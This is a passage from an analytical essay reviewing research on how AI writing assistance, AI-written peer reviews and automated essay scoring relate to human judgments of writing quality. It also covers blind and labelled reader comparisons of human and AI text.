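To get around this, Abdulhai and colleagues used essays on self-driving cars that 86 university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT. Each student had revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

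The students usually changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. When the researchers asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40% to 60% and increased adjectives by 57% to 90%. The models also replaced far more of the vocabulary than the students did, and they moved the essays in a common direction, while the students' revisions varied in direction. The AI revisions used more words for both positive and negative feelings. An automatic analysis of meaning placed them in an area that contained none of the human essays.

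Some edits changed the argument. One student had concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, asked only to revise the grammar, replaced this objection with a condition, writing that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

This seems to contradict Sourati and colleagues, who found that rewriting preserved meaning, with 87% of rewrites scoring above 0.95 in similarity to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. But the studies used different measures, and two versions of an essay can score as nearly identical because they cover the same topic, even if one drops a "perhaps". The studies also gave the models different instructions. Abdulhai and colleagues describe large shifts even from minimal edits, but their prompt for a minimal edit told the model to rewrite the essay at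 a similar length, which hardly asks it to limit its changes. When they asked for grammar corrections, the average shift was several times smaller.

The models' deletions are the most relevant change for human ratings. A student who writes "I" and tells a story about her uncle's car has presumably decided that this belongs in an essay. If she accepts an AI revision without it, readers will see a text that reflects the model's standard for good writing rather than her own.

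### AI-written peer reviews

In peer review, this problem affects the rating itself. Conference organisers use researchers' scores to decide whether to accept a paper. The researchers also list the paper's strengths and weaknesses, so a review records some of the rater's criteria, unlike a click in a preference comparison.

Emi (2025), in *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, examined the reviews for the 2026 edition of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Pangram, which sells an AI text detector, classed 15,899 of them, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. That figure is probably about right, since the detector classed no human reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated. ICLR allows reviewers to use AI if they disclose it and take responsibility for the output, but having AI write the whole review may break the conference's ethics code.

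Abdulhai and colleagues used these classifications to select about 9,000 papers that had received both a human-written review and an AI-written one. Comparing reviews of the same paper keeps differences in paper quality from affecting the results. They then used GPT-4o to identify up to three strengths and three weaknesses in each review from a fixed list of categories. The table gives the share of reviews that raised each point, calculated from the figures they report.

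| Point raised in the review | Human-written reviews | AI-written reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | 17% | 12% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | 14% | 6% |
| Writing and presentation, as a weakness | 12% | 4% |
| Relevance, as a strength | 10% | 7% |
| Novelty, as a strength | 17% | 16% |
| Practical application, as a strength | 6% | 10% |
| Reproducibility, as a strength | 2% | 4% |
| Generalization, as a weakness | 11% | 18% |
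| Scalability, as a weakness | 3% | 7% |

Human reviewers complained about clarity four times as often as about scalability, meaning whether a method still works on larger problems. In AI-written reviews, complaints about scalability were slightly more common than complaints about clarity. Praise for clarity was also rarer than in human reviews, so the models seem to have paid less attention to it rather than simply found the papers better written, perhaps because a model doesn't get tired or lost in a badly organised paper. The impact of the research also came up less often as a strength in the AI-written reviews.

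AI-written reviews also gave higher scores, averaging 4.43 against 4.13 on a scale from 0 to 10. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but its results show a difference of 0.3. Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025) does report a full-point difference in Pangram's data, but it is between the scores that AI-written reviews gave to human-written papers and to AI-written ones.

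Among the results on AI-assisted writing, these reviews come closest to showing a change in criteria. Abdulhai and colleagues go further and conclude that language models have begun to change the criteria researchers use. That is true of the reviews ICLR received as a whole, but it doesn't show that any individual reviewer's criteria changed. The study compared human-written and model-written text from the same year. The human reviews still seem to give clarity its usual prominence, though there is no data from earlier years to confirm this. A reviewer who pasted in a model's answer may care about clarity as much as before but not have applied her own standards to that review.

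The table also counts how often reviews mention a point, not how much the point affects the score. A reviewer could mention clarity in one sentence and reject the paper because of it. GPT-4o did the sorting, so it may have classified AI-written reviews somewhat differently from human ones.

Emi thinks many reviewers did not choose their scores themselves. He argues that if reviewers used AI only to phrase their own opinions, scores should not rise with the amount of AI text. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because lenient or hurried reviewers may be the ones who use AI most.

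Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, offer better evidence from earlier ICLR editions. They compared reviews of the same paper and found that reviews with signs of AI assistance gave higher scores than the others. The gap was 0.24 points for papers written without much AI and 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers. The difference between these gaps could be chance rather than favouritism towards AI-assisted papers. It could also arise because AI-assisted reviews were more lenient mainly towards weak papers, and AI-assisted papers were more often weak.

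The researchers then had GPT-4o review 540 papers from the 2025 edition by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, and its scores averaged 1.62 points above the human scores for human-written papers and 2.25 points above for AI-assisted ones. So the scores in AI-assisted reviews had moved about 15% of the way from the human scores to GPT-4o's. That average shift could result from all the reviewers who used AI changing their scores a little, or from a small minority copying the model's score while the rest ignored it. Only the first would suggest that AI help changes how most reviewers judge a paper.

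Even the fully AI-written reviews of 2026 averaged 4.43, far below GPT-4o's usual 6 or 7. Their reviewers may have used stricter models or prompts, but many probably had AI write the text and chose the score themselves. Senior reviewers, who make the final recommendation, also seem to keep some independence from AI. Sharma and colleagues found that senior reviewers who used AI were more likely than those who didn't to accept a paper with the same scores, whereas GPT-4o on its own would have accepted far fewer papers than they did.

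Such reviews can also end up in training data. Sharma and colleagues avoided GPT-5 in their experiment because they thought it had very likely been trained on the original ICLR reviews. A future model trained on the 2026 reviews will learn to give clarity somewhat less weight, even if human reviewers value it as much as before.

### Writing and judging after the help is gone

Few experiments have taken the AI away to test whether its effects last. De Rooij and Biskjaer report signs that people's ideas stay more alike after they stop using AI, but this evidence comes from a small subset of their 19 studies, and they told Dolan it is preliminary.

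*When ChatGPT is gone* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports one such experiment with 61 students. Everyone completed two creative tasks a day for a week, listing unusual uses for an everyday object and proposing new features for a product. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT on days 2 to 6, but nobody could use it on days 1 and 7 or in a follow-up a month later.

While the students had ChatGPT, they clearly did better than the control group. On day 7, almost all of that advantage had gone. But a month later, when asked for uses for a sponge, the former ChatGPT users still gave ideas that were more similar to each other than the control group's were (average similarity 0.39 against 0.33). On the first day, the two groups had been almost identical. This is evidence that using ChatGPT carries over into what people later produce without it, and the effect lasted much longer than the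 few minutes in the word-choice experiment by Yakura's group. The finding still needs to be replicated, since there were only about 30 students in each group and a single follow-up task.

The experiment also included a small test of judgement. The students picked the most creative idea from each of their lists of uses, and Liu and colleagues measured how far it fell short of the idea outside raters had scored highest. On day 7, without ChatGPT, the two groups judged their ideas about equally well. The former ChatGPT users picked ideas that were on average 1.03 points less novel than their best, compared with 0.97 points for the control group.

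That result is mildly reassuring, but it measures how well students' judgments of their own ideas matched those of two raters, not which features the students valued. A student who had come to prefer neat, practical ideas after five days with ChatGPT could still agree with the raters as often as before. None of these experiments had people use AI for a while and then judge other people's writing without it, as raters must.

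## Automated essay scoring as a historical case

Testing companies used automated essay scoring long before chatbots. A program predicts the mark human readers would give a student's essay, based on features it can measure, such as length and vocabulary. A reward model similarly predicts how people would rate a chatbot's answers. Essay scoring is therefore an older case of people working under a machine's standard for good writing, and it offers some evidence on whether they came to share that standard.

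### How the machines learned to mark

Ellis Page began Project Essay Grade at the University of Connecticut in December 1964. In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he separated the qualities a human reader cares about from the features a computer can count. He called a quality such as apt word choice a "trin", for intrinsic variable. A countable stand-in for it, such as the share of uncommon words, was a "prox". At first he wanted only to reproduce teachers' ratings, without much concern for how the teachers arrived at them.

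At least four teachers independently rated 272 essays by pupils in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and a program measured 30 features (proxes) of each. Page then used multiple regression to find the weights that brought the weighted sum of the features as close as possible to the human ratings. Teachers gave higher ratings to essays whose words were longer on average (a correlation of 0.51) or varied more in length (0.53), and lower ratings to essays with many common words (−0.48). Essay length had a correlation of only 0.32 with the ratings, but it got the largest weight in the formula, presumably because the word measures overlap with each other and length adds information they lack.

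The program's scores correlated with the teachers' ratings at 0.71. For a stricter test, Page fitted the weights to 138 essays and had the program mark another 138. Scores from the program and four human judges correlated with one another at between 0.44 and 0.61, and in the title of the results table, Page asked which judge was the computer. In a further study, the program predicted teachers' ratings of creativity (0.71) about as well as their ratings of mechanics (0.69). The program couldn't recognise an original idea, so the essays that teachers found creative must also have shared countable features.

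Page revived his essay-scoring project in the 1990s with 1,314 essays from an exam for new teachers. Education Week (1995) reported on the new version and noted that human raters tend to give longer essays higher scores. Human raters had this preference before the scoring program learned it, and it also appears in ratings of chatbot answers.

ETS, which runs the GRE exam for graduate schools, has used a program called e-rater to score essays since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) describes a version with ten features. Four are error rates, two measure how rare and how long the words are, and two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of already scored essays on the same topic. The "organization" feature measures how far the essay falls short of a standard plan with an introduction, three paragraphs that each make and support a point, and a conclusion.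 A fourth main point earns nothing extra. The "development" feature is the average length of these parts.

The final score is a weighted average, and ETS can fit the weights to human scores or have experts set them. When Attali and Burstein fitted them, organization and development generally counted most, while the two topic features made up only 15% of the total. None of the ten features measures whether a claim is true.

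A formula with just two features shows how a longer but emptier essay can win. Suppose a developer fits the formula to several hundred marked essays, on a scale from 1 to 6, and gets

score = 0.005 × number of words + 0.5 × average letters per word

One student argues in 250 words averaging 4.2 letters that her school should start later. She explains that the only bus from her village arrives after the first bell, and works out what an earlier bus would cost. She gets 1.25 points for essay length and 2.1 for word length, a total of 3.35. Another student writes 500 words averaging 4.8 letters, and repeats in every paragraph that punctuality constitutes a fundamental consideration for contemporary society. He gets 2.5 + 2.4 = 4.9, though a teacher might give her a 5 and him a 3.

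The formula could still score most essays correctly, because students who write more in half an hour usually have more to say. But it adds half a point for every extra hundred words, regardless of content, so a student who learns this can raise their score by padding the essay.

Attali and Burstein wrote that a scorer using length alone would agree with human raters almost as well as the raters agree with each other, but would clearly be invalid. They tried to make their features independent of length, with partial success. To handle essays without mistakes, e-rater added one to each error count before dividing by the number of words, so a long essay with no mistakes got a lower error rate than a short one with no mistakes.

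### Fooling the scorers

In an early test of e-rater, ETS invited outside experts in writing, computational linguistics and related fields to write essays that they expected the program to score too high or too low (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2001, *Stumping E-Rater*). The experts found it easier to get a score that was too high, and repeating the same paragraphs could be enough. Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater could fail as the only scorer on an important exam. ETS paired it with a human rater on the GMAT, a business school exam, and later versions of e-rater flag repetitive and off-topic essays.

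In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates used ETS's published list of features to design the BABEL Generator, a program that writes nonsense. It takes one to three keywords and produces long paragraphs full of rare words. Perelman (2020) reports in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that he submitted 38 of its essays to ETS's practice site for the GRE. All of them scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. One of those 16 contained the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

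Length seems to have helped, since 14 of the 16 top-scoring essays had between 950 and 999 words. Perelman contrasts them with the Gettysburg Address, which has 271 words. When Mark Shermis, a supporter of machine scoring, ran Lincoln's address through several early programs, the speech got only 2s and 3s.

Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) gave ETS's reply in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*. They generated 106,239 BABEL essays and confirmed that the 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter but still far too generous. So they trained a separate detector, which sorted 41,260 test essays into BABEL and human ones without error. When they ran it on 434,656 essays from real exams, it flagged fewer than 100. Human raters had already given all but one of those a 1 or less, or declared them unscorable.

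Perelman calls the detector for BABEL's nonsense essays a solution in search of a problem, because students can't run BABEL in an exam room, though they can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs. He compares e-rater to a visitor who sees walls of books and concludes that the owner is well read, though decorators buy books by the shelf-foot. He seems to be right that the detector recognises one odd style of nonsense but leaves the scoring formula unchanged.

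His own experiment shows less about real exams, though. ETS says that it sends essays from exams like the GRE to more human raters when e-rater's score is far from a human's, and that it then usually discards e-rater's score. Using a moderate number of fancy words also seems to have little effect on scores. Cahill and colleagues describe an earlier ETS experiment that replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

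Test takers also memorise templates, which are more practical than nonsense essays. A template is a finished essay with gaps for the topic. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes their use in the Pearson Test of English, whose results can affect a person's job, education or right to live in a country. One template that circulates online begins, "One of the most conspicuous trends of today's world is a colossal upsurge".

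Pearson's detector caught 32 of 55 heavily templated essays in a test and flagged none of the 51 others. Once the company began using the first version, its detection rate steadily fell. Influencers and forums were telling people that the "algorithm had changed", and test takers had switched to new templates. The same thing has happened after each update.

### What students and teachers took from the machine

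Templates are good evidence that machine scoring changes what people write, but poor evidence that it changes what they admire, since a test taker who needs a visa may write "colossal upsurge" and still find it silly. Since Pearson began detecting templates, the advice in online videos has shifted toward addressing the question, putting more than a single word in each gap and writing correct English. People who had come to like the templates for their own sake would presumably have been slower to give them up.

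Perelman predicts that if machines score important exams, teachers will have to drill students in word lists, inflated prose and the five-paragraph essay. The writing scholars Herrington and Moran worry that machine scoring may teach students to value surface features over content, according to an annotated bibliography from NCTE, the American association of English teachers.

These are arguments about what is likely to happen, and students were evidently writing to a formula for human readers before e-rater existed. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, where human readers found a whole batch of papers with "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph after paragraph.

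However, automated scoring may reward formulaic writing that would not fool a human rater. ETS researchers found that e-rater scored GRE essays from mainland China, on average, over half a point higher than human raters did. They suggested that coaching schools might be part of the explanation, because a human can notice that a memorised passage is off topic, while e-rater detects only its good grammar and structure.

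Texas has moved most of its essay marking to machines. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), an engine trained on human scores marks every written answer on the English-language version of the state's school tests. At least a quarter of the answers then go to people, whose scores replace the engine's. According to The Austin Chronicle, the state hired almost 10,000 fewer scorers in 2024 than the year before and saved about $9.8 million.

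The newspaper also interviewed Sarah Walker, who teaches tenth-graders in Austin. She thinks she had AI mark one of her class's practice essays so that students could see feedback from the kind of evaluator they would face. This is a mild case of teaching to the scorer. But Walker also had her students write a long research paper by hand, and says she would rather get an unpolished essay than an AI-generated one. She seems to prepare students for the machine's criteria without adopting them herself. Other teachers may react differently, and one interview can't show how common either response is.

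Texas could supply much better evidence because human scorers still mark all of its Spanish-language tests. If machine scoring changes how students write, essays on the English tests should have become longer or more formulaic since the switch, compared with those on the Spanish tests. The two groups of students differ in other ways, but researchers could compare the change within each group.

Australia's testing authority tried out four automated scoring systems for NAPLAN, the national school tests, and the differences from human marks were not statistically significant, according to iTnews' *NAPLAN authority finds software can mark exams as well as teachers*. Perelman's *Automated Essay Scoring and NAPLAN* (2017) criticised the plan to use them, and education ministers rejected the plan in December 2017 (The Educator, *NAPLAN ‘robot-marking’ plan scrapped*). New Zealand's qualifications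 authority (NZQA), by contrast, has used automated scoring alongside human marking since 2025, according to its *AI marking for Literacy Writing assessments*.

### What happened to the human scorers

People who score essays alongside a machine are the closest parallel to people who rate chatbot output. In *Scoring with the computer*, Attali, Lewis and Steier (2013) had experienced raters score GRE essays under several conditions. When the raters could see the automated scores, their own scores became more reliable and more similar to the automated ones.

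Suppose two raters would give an essay a 3 and a 5, but both see that the machine gave it a 4. If each moves halfway towards the machine's score, they give it 3.5 and 4.5, and their disagreement halves. A testing company that judges its raters by how well they agree would record this as an improvement. It might be one, since Attali and Burstein found that e-rater's scores were about as consistent from one essay to the next as the average of two human raters. But Attali and colleagues point out that machines are weak at judging content and other higher-order aspects of writing. The company needs human raters to judge these, and a human score that has moved towards the machine's reflects less of the rater's independent judgement.

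Attali and colleagues' result shows an effect of having the machine's scores on the screen. It doesn't show that the raters would have scored differently afterwards, with those scores hidden. Still, if a company trained its next scoring engine on ratings that people gave while looking at the current engine's scores, the new engine would partly learn from the old one, even if no rater's own standards had changed.

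Companies can also use machine scores to check the raters. *Human rater monitoring with automated scoring engines* (2019) tests the use of automated scores to judge which raters are accurate. Monitoring is useful because raters differ in severity and can be inconsistent. But a rater who gives credit for a good argument in plain words will look inaccurate if the engine gives none. If the company retrains or drops such raters, its panel will move towards the engine's criteria, even if the remaining raters think as they did before.

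Repeated exposure to templates can also make raters stricter. Samant and colleagues report that raters often give a test taker the benefit of the doubt the first time they see a template, and realise only after reading nearly the same sentences several times that the earlier essay should have lost credit too. These raters have learned where the sentences came from, but their taste in prose may not have changed. A rater who recognises a template can therefore give an essay a lower mark than one who doesn't, without being biased. Readers who have learned to spot phrases a chatbot often uses may be in a similar position.

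Some signs suggest that human scorers have kept their own criteria. In Texas, the Dallas school district sent more than 5,000 tests for human rescoring in 2025, and about a third came back with higher scores. This is weak evidence, because the district chose which tests to send and two human scorers might also have disagreed on many of them. *AI-assisted Writing* (Hao, 2026) gives a better comparison from ETS, where e-rater scored AI-generated GRE essays higher than trained human raters did. AI-written essays do very well on grammar and organization, and e-rater's weights are based on the assumption that such polish usually comes with good reasoning. The human raters followed a rubric that covers reasoning and evidence. If working in a field with machine scoring had taught them to judge as e-rater does, the gap should have been small.

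### How chatbots differ from essay scorers

Human scorers read essays written by students, so an automated scoring system could influence them only through the scores it gave. People who rate chatbot answers read the model's own prose, which gives them far more opportunity to absorb its style.

Students, too, mostly saw a score rather than a text to imitate. ETS's classroom service, Criterion, also told them which parts of the standard essay plan were missing, and according to Perelman it flagged any paragraph with fewer than four sentences. Templates did give students a text to copy, but coaching companies and influencers wrote them by guessing what would score well. A chatbot can mark an essay, list its faults and write a better version within a minute. The lack of clear evidence that automated scorers changed anyone's taste is therefore not very reassuring about chatbots.

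Chatbots may also change the official criteria, in the opposite direction from what critics of e-rater feared. Hao argues that scoring systems should now give less weight to surface features of language and more to reasoning, evidence and depth of analysis, because AI can supply the surface features with almost no effort. If testing companies do this, correct grammar and a tidy five-part structure will earn students fewer points than before, even when they wrote every word themselves.

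## Blind comparisons of human and AI text

Researchers test whether people like AI-written text by showing it beside human writing without saying which is which. In many blind comparisons, ordinary readers prefer the AI version. Readers usually rate a text lower when they are told that AI wrote it. Both results matter for human ratings because raters are seldom told who wrote a text but often guess.

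### Stories that readers enjoy and call kitsch

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. They had GPT-4o reduce each one to a short premise, then write a new story of the same length from the premise alone. One premise was a parent's guilt over a loss caused by neglect and drinking. The human story leaves the father drinking on a park bench, with nobody to return to. In GPT-4o's story, the father feels "a flicker of resolve" and thinks he might honour his daughter's memory by changing.

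The researchers recruited 101 people online and showed them pairs of stories without saying where either came from. People enjoyed the AI story more in 67% of 505 comparisons (95% confidence interval 63% to 71%). The uncertainty is larger than this range suggests, because the interval was calculated as if the 505 answers were independent. Each person gave about five answers, and there were only ten pairs of stories.

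Participants also said which story was kitschier. In a pilot with 60 people, votes had split almost evenly because people meant different things by "kitsch", so each person in the main study first chose one of four definitions. The last two columns of the table show estimates that adjust for differences between participants and between story pairs.

| Definition of kitsch | People | Called the AI story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more after calling the human story kitschier | Enjoyed the AI story more after calling the AI story kitschier |
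|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotionally charged | 35 | 85.1% | 50.0% | 63.8% |
| Easy to read and understand | 17 | 70.6% | 52.0% | 80.0% |
| Bad art | 22 | 31.8% | 90.7% | 28.6% |
| Niche taste | 27 | 42.2% | 64.1% | 71.9% |

The definition of kitsch changed which story people called kitsch but had little effect on which one they enjoyed. In every group, about 60% to 72% of choices favoured the AI story. People who defined kitsch as bad art rarely enjoyed a story they had called kitsch. When people who defined it as easy reading found the AI story kitschier, they usually also judged it better.

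Klinge and colleagues explain this with research showing that people like things they can process easily. They add that training on human preferences rewards mass appeal. If so, readers already had this taste and the models learned it from them. That is plausible, but the study didn't include a model without preference training, so it can't test the idea.

Readers don't always prefer AI text. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), they still favoured human literary translations. SmarterX's *54% of Readers Preferred the Machine* took its headline from a New York Times quiz with five pairs of passages, but the splits listed in *Problems with AI prose* average only 51% for AI. The average falls to 48% without the pair in which a passage by the astronomer Carl Sagan lost to the AI passage by 35% to 65%.

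### Researchers reading polished papers

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, 2026) tested the more common case, in which a person writes a text and AI revises it. Miletić and Falk asked GPT-3.5 to improve paragraphs from 2022 papers on language technology, using prompts that colleagues and students said they used. Twenty researchers in the field compared 200 pairs of originals and revisions, with two judging each pair.

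The researchers preferred the AI revisions for clarity (Cohen's d = 0.38) and excitement (0.26). Both effects are modest; Cohen's d is the average preference divided by the spread of the answers. They preferred the revisions only slightly for authenticity (0.12), and the difference in trustworthiness (0.10) could be due to chance. Miletić and Falk had picked the pairs from those in which the revision differed most from the original, so a typical revision probably has a smaller effect.

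Five of the researchers gave interviews afterwards and were generally negative about AI writing. This doesn't show that people who dislike AI prose prefer it when they don't know the source, because the favourable ratings combine the judgments of all 20 researchers, and these five may have been the ones who preferred the originals. Most of the five had also guessed which texts were AI-revised, though without much confidence.

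### Trained writers and lay readers

Training in writing makes a large difference. For *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of 200 to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions and sample passages. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

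The 28 writers and 131 college-educated lay readers then judged pairs of human and AI passages. No writer judged a pair that included their own passage. The majority vote of three writers or five lay readers decided each pair. The table shows how often the AI passage won.

| AI passage and question | Trained writers | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| Prompted, closeness to the author's style | 28.0% | 47.3% |
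| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 62.2% | 68.9% |
| Fine-tuned, closeness to the author's style | 81.1% | 80.0% |

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger version with 516 lay readers and 10,920 individual judgements. When trained writers judged prompted AI text against human text for quality, they chose the AI passage about 27% of the time. The paper gives this as an odds ratio of 0.13 and describes it as roughly an eightfold preference for human work, which makes the preference sound more extreme than it is. The ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one. Since each is the inverse of the other, the result is the square of the ordinary odds. For fine-tuned text, the ratios of 1.87 and 5.42 mean that writers chose the AI passage 58% of the time and lay readers chose it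 70% of the time.

Majority voting can explain why the table looks more lopsided than these figures. If three judges each independently pick the human passage 73.5% of the time, the majority picks it about 83% of the time.

The two groups also gave different reasons. Lay readers often praised text that flowed well and was easy to follow. One complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", although Wallace is known for very long sentences. The trained writers paid more attention to narrative voice, imagery and what a character's observations reveal. They also agreed with each other much more. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement on the quality of prompted text was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for lay readers. A reward model trained on the lay readers' choices would learn a mild average preference that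 few of them consistently shared.

The writers may have recognised the AI text even though its source was hidden. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers chose a prompted passage less often when the detector rated it more likely to be AI-generated, while lay readers showed no such aversion. The stylistic features the researchers measured, chiefly cliché density, explained only about 16% of this effect. The writers may have noticed other weaknesses, or recognised AI prose and marked it down for that.

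### Writers who lost confidence in their taste

A few weeks later, Chakrabarty and Dhillon told the writers which passages had come from AI and interviewed 21 of them for about an hour each. Several were shaken. One, who had thought they were good at spotting AI essays, found the fine-tuned passages "surprising and frightening". Another began to doubt their command of language after losing to an AI imitation of Roxane Gay, whom they admired and had felt confident imitating. A third said "you want to always be picking the person", and was more disappointed that they had chosen AI passages themselves than that other people had.

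Some writers questioned their criteria. One worried that they had looked mainly for readability and had chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Others put less weight on polish and more on the process behind a text, and described writing as a way of thinking or a record of human experience. If they apply these new standards, contact with AI will have made them value the style of AI text less.

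But the interviews probably made the loss of confidence look worse. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred AI to the writer's own work, and in the other five, the writer had preferred AI to a colleague's. No writer received a similar list of pairs in which the human passage had won, though these were the large majority with prompted AI. The researchers also didn't ask the writers to judge new passages afterwards, so it's unclear whether a writer who says readability misled her would still choose the more readable passage next time.

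### The same text with a different label

Experiments with labels keep the text the same and change what readers believe about its source. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of these from Barbara Wright's English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. They asked 556 people which version better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or science fiction.

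People who saw no labels chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time. The share was 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% with the labels swapped. The 13.7-point difference between the two labeled conditions may partly reflect Queneau's fame, since the human label named him and his translator. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with neutral labels, but only on AI models acting as judges, which had shown a larger bias than people.

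Readers relied less on the label when they could check the text. In one exercise that banned the letter "e", GPT-4 used it nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose GPT-4's version when it was correctly labeled, but only 6 of 33 did when it was labeled as human-written. The samples are small, but readers did not appear to be more forgiving of the mistakes when the text was attributed to a human.

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of label experiments, 16 in all, with 27,491 people. Readers rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross in *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing*, so a rating of 5 would become about 4.7. Readers' sense that the work was less authentic explained the drop better than the other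 factors the researchers measured.

Dolan (2026), in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, describes how Raj and colleagues tried to remove the penalty. They varied the genre, gave the AI a name and a gender, had people read about its abilities first, and asked some readers to judge coherence and logic instead of artistic merit. None of these changes reliably worked. Describing the AI as a tool used by a human writer didn't help either, and the researchers tested this on award-winning human stories as well as on AI ones.

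People seem more forgiving, though, when the text expresses their own views. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), participants wrote an opinion paragraph and then edited an AI version of it. They preferred the AI version in 63% of 4,503 cases, even though they knew AI had written it.

### How a text can be both liked and marked down

Blind and labelled results are compatible if a reader's verdict depends on the text and on its supposed source. The Bradley–Terry score gap, the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing the AI version, lets us compare the two influences in the Queneau experiment:

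- No labels: ln(0.553 / 0.447) = 0.21
- Correct labels: ln(0.478 / 0.522) = −0.09
- Swapped labels: ln(0.615 / 0.385) = 0.47

GPT-4's text had a lead of about 0.2 in log-odds. Correct labels lowered it by 0.30 and swapped labels raised it by 0.26, so the labels mattered slightly more than the difference between the texts. AI text with a bigger lead would still win when correctly labeled. The 67% preference in the kitsch study is a lead of 0.71, and a label penalty of 0.30 would reduce the preference only to about 60%, assuming the penalty is the same for short stories, which nobody has checked.

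Readers can also change their rating of a text after learning its source. One participant in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found a text well written, then lowered the rating after disclosure because AI involvement made it seem to lack "a soul". AI had contributed only 20% of the text. The participant may have kept the same criteria for prose and added authorship as another criterion.

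### Raters who suspect a source

Raters who suspect that a text was written by AI may be wrong. In *What do "which is A.I.?" quizzes tell us?*, Read discusses a 2024 study in which people identified the source of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, worse than chance. They tended to mistake the AI poems for human ones. In that situation, a bias against AI would lower the ratings of poems by humans.

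*Too Good to Be Real?* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many readers recognise AI style and like it anyway. The study compared AI answers with human ones from the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora and from Reddit. Its 100 raters found the AI answer less human-like in 93.3% of 134 comparisons but preferred it in 60.4%. They made both judgements on the same screen, so one judgement may have influenced the other.

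Readers can also suspect AI because they already dislike a text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examined marketplace reviews of books that carried no AI label. Reviewers who suspected AI complained much more about shallow content and poor presentation than other reviewers did. They seem to have been disappointed first and then blamed AI. So if a rater gives a low score and mentions AI, a developer can't assume that prejudice against AI lowered the score.

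How raters judge a text also depends on what they believe about the other texts they see. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment with identical Airbnb host profiles, in which labeling a profile as AI-written reduced trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. In an ordinary preference comparison, models wrote both answers. A rater who knows this may dislike AI writing, but the dislike counts equally against both answers and so doesn't affect which one they prefer.

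A rater's bias against AI text won't cancel out if one answer looks more like AI than the other. If she marks down bulleted sleep advice because it reminds her of a chatbot, the reward model learns to score bullets lower, even if they made the advice easier to use. Other raters may not share her reaction. *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?* (2024) found that disclosing AI help often lowered a text's ratings and increased disagreement about it. Companies can hide the source of an answer, but raters may still recognize it from the style, which is harder to hide.

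### More exposure and one-time preferences

For *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025), Lu, Jeuring and Gatt had 38 people go through a role-play negotiation exercise and compare scripted human replies with those of a fine-tuned Llama 3 model. Ratings of the human replies rose slightly over the conversation, while ratings of the AI replies fell. On a five-point scale of overall quality, the gap shifted against the AI by 0.029 points per turn, or about 0.6 points from the first of the 23 turns to the last. If people simply came to like whatever they saw often, ratings of the AI replies should have risen.

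This shows that people don't always like AI text more as they read more of it, but it doesn't show that exposure caused the fall. Lu and colleagues think the model's replies got worse as the conversation grew longer, which is a simpler explanation. Each person judged only 11 or 12 of the turns, so those who rated later turns hadn't always read more AI text. When people chose between the two replies, the share who preferred the AI's showed no significant trend. It ranged from 5% at one turn to 68% at another, so the particular reply seems to have mattered far more than its place in the conversation.

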